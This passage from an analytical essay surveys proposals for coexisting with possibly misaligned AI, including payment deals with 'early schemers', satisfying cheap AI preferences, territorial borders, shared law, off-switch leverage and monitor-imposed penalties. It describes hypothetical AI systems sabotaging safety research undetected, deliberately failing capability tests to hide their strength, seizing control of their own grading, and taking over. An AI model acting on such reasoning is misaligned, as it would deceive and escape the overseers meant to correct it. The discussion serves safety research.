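For a weak system, both shares are small, so people could make up for an uncertain promise by offering slightly more. This supports Shlegeris's view. At a 50% chance of takeover, a deal without secure rights would leave people with nothing. Secure rights make a deal possible, but people would still have to give up more than half of everything. At 90%, neither payment nor rights would help.

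### Deals with systems that can't yet take over

Shlegeris, Julian Stastny and Olli Järviniemi developed the idea of payment in *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The paper describes an imaginary AI system in March 2028 that has automated software engineering. The system is misaligned but too weak to take over, so it sabotages safety research without being caught. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually takes over.

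Under the proposed deal, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the first system's interests. In return, the system would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report any security flaws it knew about. Most of the money would stay invested until people had tools good enough to check whether the system had kept its side. The system would have a reason to accept because its successor will soon replace it and may not share its goals. Stastny and colleagues have in mind systems with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

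Such deals could leave people better off. Suppose people lose everything if the successor takes over, and promising the first system 2% of future resources reduces the chance of a takeover from 20% to 15%. People's expected share then rises from 80% to about 83%.

The system may not believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have so much control over what AI systems see and remember that a system can't easily tell a real promise from a test. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests favouring deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, without relying on people's long-term promises. This would make the offer more believable, but people couldn't wait for better tools to check for hidden sabotage.

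A more basic limit is that AI systems able to take over will probably refuse these deals, as Shlegeris (2025) accepts in *Linkpost*. The deals can't restrain an AI system that no longer needs people. They can only help people learn enough to avoid building a dangerous system, and they fail if the company hears the first system's confession and deploys its successor anyway.

### Giving AI systems what is cheap to give

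Some AI systems may have unintended goals that people could easily satisfy. In March 2026, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposed giving such systems what they want as long as developers don't catch them behaving dangerously. If a model wants high grades, for example, developers could give it nearly full marks for every task, plus a small bonus for good work.

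To find out how large a reward is enough, developers would offer the model a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the model valued the two equally. A model with only cheap goals would then have a reason to seize control only if its chance of success exceeded 99% multiplied by its confidence that developers would keep providing the reward. If it was 80% confident, it would need about a 79% chance of success.

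Unlike legal rights, this would not allow ambitious AI systems to compete with people for land and energy. But developers would have to find out what preferences a model has. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having any, and it is unclear how reliable those denials are.

Satisfying a model's harmless goals could also make it more dangerous. Redwood Research gives the example of a model whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Once the model has all the grades it wants, the ambitious motives may direct nearly everything it does, although the risk of losing its grades would still make it more cautious. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that satisfying most of a system's goals is not enough if even one can never be satisfied.

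Redwood Research accepts that the method will not work forever. A system that was almost certain to win could take control of the grading and give itself full marks. It might then leave people alone if all its goals were easy to satisfy, but it would do so because of what it wanted, not because people were rewarding it.

### Better tests, borders and votes

Goldstein proposes remedies for the three causes of war that seem especially likely between people and AI systems. Researchers could reduce disagreement about who would win by developing better tests of military abilities and running war games that involve AI. People could slow power shifts by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. They could keep a war limited by separating military AI systems from civilian ones and giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

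Slower growth and better tests would mainly help during the transition. Slower growth would reduce the motive for preventive war and leave more time to negotiate, but AI systems could still become independent later. Better tests could help both sides agree on the odds of winning a war. But if they agreed that the AI side was 99% likely to win, people could expect only a very small share.

A border that left Antarctica to AI systems might last longer, because it gives both sides an obvious place to stop. But Antarctica is only about a tenth of the world's land, so if AI systems with an insatiable goal filled it, they would need more than all the land on Earth after doubling their space four more times. They would stay behind the border only if crossing it would harm them. Goldstein also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that enemies publish price lists for military attacks.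 People could announce which computing cluster they would destroy for each city they lost, but this threat too would work only while people could carry it out.

Goldstein proposes including AI systems in existing democracies or helping them form a democratic state, because democracies almost never fight each other. A commenter on Barnett's post suggests that democracy prevents civil wars partly because a losing party can hope to win the next election. People would lose that hope if AI voters permanently outnumbered them. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company running 100 million copies of one model could create an AI majority immediately. But if all the copies shared a single vote, they would gain little from taking part. A constitution could let each side veto laws that affect its basic interests, but someone would still have to make the majority obey it.

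Goldstein also suggests using many different AI designs, because systems that think differently may find it harder to act together. Schelling gives the example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. The attack on Hugging Face gives Goldstein's idea some support, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model. Variety could protect people even if they had nothing to sell, but only if the systems didn't learn to make agreements that left people out.

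### Shared law or shared values?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks sharing laws with AI systems matters more than sharing values with them. In *Prefer law to values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares living with far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they care less about whether the locals value those skills than about whether the locals will rob them. If the machines keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on what they own.

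Property rights could keep the peace even when people are no longer needed if, as Barnett argues, AI systems rely on the same property rules among themselves. Suppose people own 2% of all wealth and many separate AI systems own the rest. If seizing people's property made the AI systems doubt the safety of their own, they might lose 5% of their wealth through less trade and more spending on security, so they would be better off leaving people alone. But if they could single people out so clearly that no AI system felt threatened, they might lose only 0.1%, and they would gain by seizing the property.

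In Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that people and machines live mixed together under the same institutions, with as few formal differences as possible, which would make people harder to single out. This conflicts with Goldstein's idea of a separate territory. Hanson's approach seems better at protecting property, since an AI state would not need to share property law with people. In a war, though, mixing could protect AI systems more than people because, as Goldstein notes, people could not easily attack data centres inside their own cities without killing many of their own side.

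Law also has the advantage that people can check whether someone follows a rule more easily than they can check what someone values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a response to Hanson, gives the example of a company's toilet breaks. Establishing whether the company gave its employees proper breaks is hard, but establishing whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values is almost impossible. The response makes an exception for a single AI system that quickly gains control of everything. That system's values would matter most, because nobody could hold it to a rule.

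Someone also has to enforce the law. Byrnes argues that honest police forces and courts are possible because most people care about doing what others consider right. If almost every police officer, judge and soldier were an AI system that cared only about its own interests, they could break the law together. Mohseni concludes that once people lose their leverage, a law can bind AI systems only if another AI system enforces it or the systems have a constraint built into them. The AI enforcer would have to care about people, and a built-in constraint is a form of alignment.

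Mohseni's reply is persuasive, but an enforcer that did not care about people might still protect them if AI systems that owned property needed the same law to protect themselves. This protection would be fragile, since it requires those systems to have separate interests and no easy way to exclude people. It would not work against one dominant system, or against many copies that shared a goal and did not need property law among themselves.

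### What to do while people still have leverage

People may lose their leverage over AI systems, so Mohseni recommends several steps to take before then. One is to track how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power. The decision to halt AI development should not be based only on measured capability, because that gives capable systems a reason to hide their strength by deliberately failing tests. Dependence on people should be harder to fake, because a chip factory that runs without workers is hard to hide.

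Mohseni also advises people to keep the ability to inflict losses on AI systems. In the earlier trade example, a fully independent system that cared nothing for people would leave them as well off as before AI only if they could destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. As the system grew, people would need an off-switch for more than a fifth of all new capacity too. But a system that built its own data centres would have a strong reason to leave the switches out.

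This advice conflicts with Barnett's view that people are safer when they threaten nobody. An off-switch gives people leverage, but it also gives an AI system a reason to attack whoever holds it. Giving up the switch would make sense only if people had so little worth taking that the system had no other reason to attack them.

Mohseni's third recommendation is to bind AI systems to future terms while people can still halt development, because later terms will reflect the systems' greater bargaining power. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) also argues for acting early because some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. For example, if people and AI systems each thought they might end up weaker, they could agree that the stronger side would leave the other a fifth of all resources. A side that had already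 clearly won would gain nothing by signing.

An early agreement still has to hold after the balance of power changes. Mohseni warns that any mechanism for enforcing it may have to bind a system that can later outthink the people who built it. No such mechanism exists yet, so this recommendation is closer to a research problem than a policy governments could adopt now.

### Penalties for misaligned systems

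Any arrangement also has to survive competition among AI systems. In Mohseni's model of competing variants, aligned variants leave a share of resources to people, and misaligned ones spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as that share. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of their resources that monitors take.

Suppose aligned variants leave people 20% of their resources, and monitors detect half of the misaligned ones. To remove the advantage of being misaligned, the penalty for detected variants must take at least 40% of their resources. An aligned variant that starts with 100 units keeps 80. A misaligned variant keeps 100 if it goes undetected and 60 if it is detected, an average of 80.

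If the penalty takes only 30% of a caught variant's resources, misaligned variants keep 85% of theirs on average. Starting with 1% of all resources, they would own more than half after about 76 rounds of growth. A larger penalty can make up for some loss of detection. If monitors detect 30% of misaligned variants, they must take two-thirds of the resources of each one they catch to keep the misaligned share from growing. If they detect fewer than 20%, the share grows even if they take everything.

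Penalties in this model include a developer retiring an AI system and customers leaving it. Today a developer can delete a misaligned system completely, so even fairly poor detection might be enough to deter misbehaviour. But losing customers would not deter an AI system that ran its own data centres, and its former developer might have no way to delete it.

AI monitors could become misaligned too, so Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. People would qualify, but to impose penalties they would need power over AI systems that no longer depended on them.
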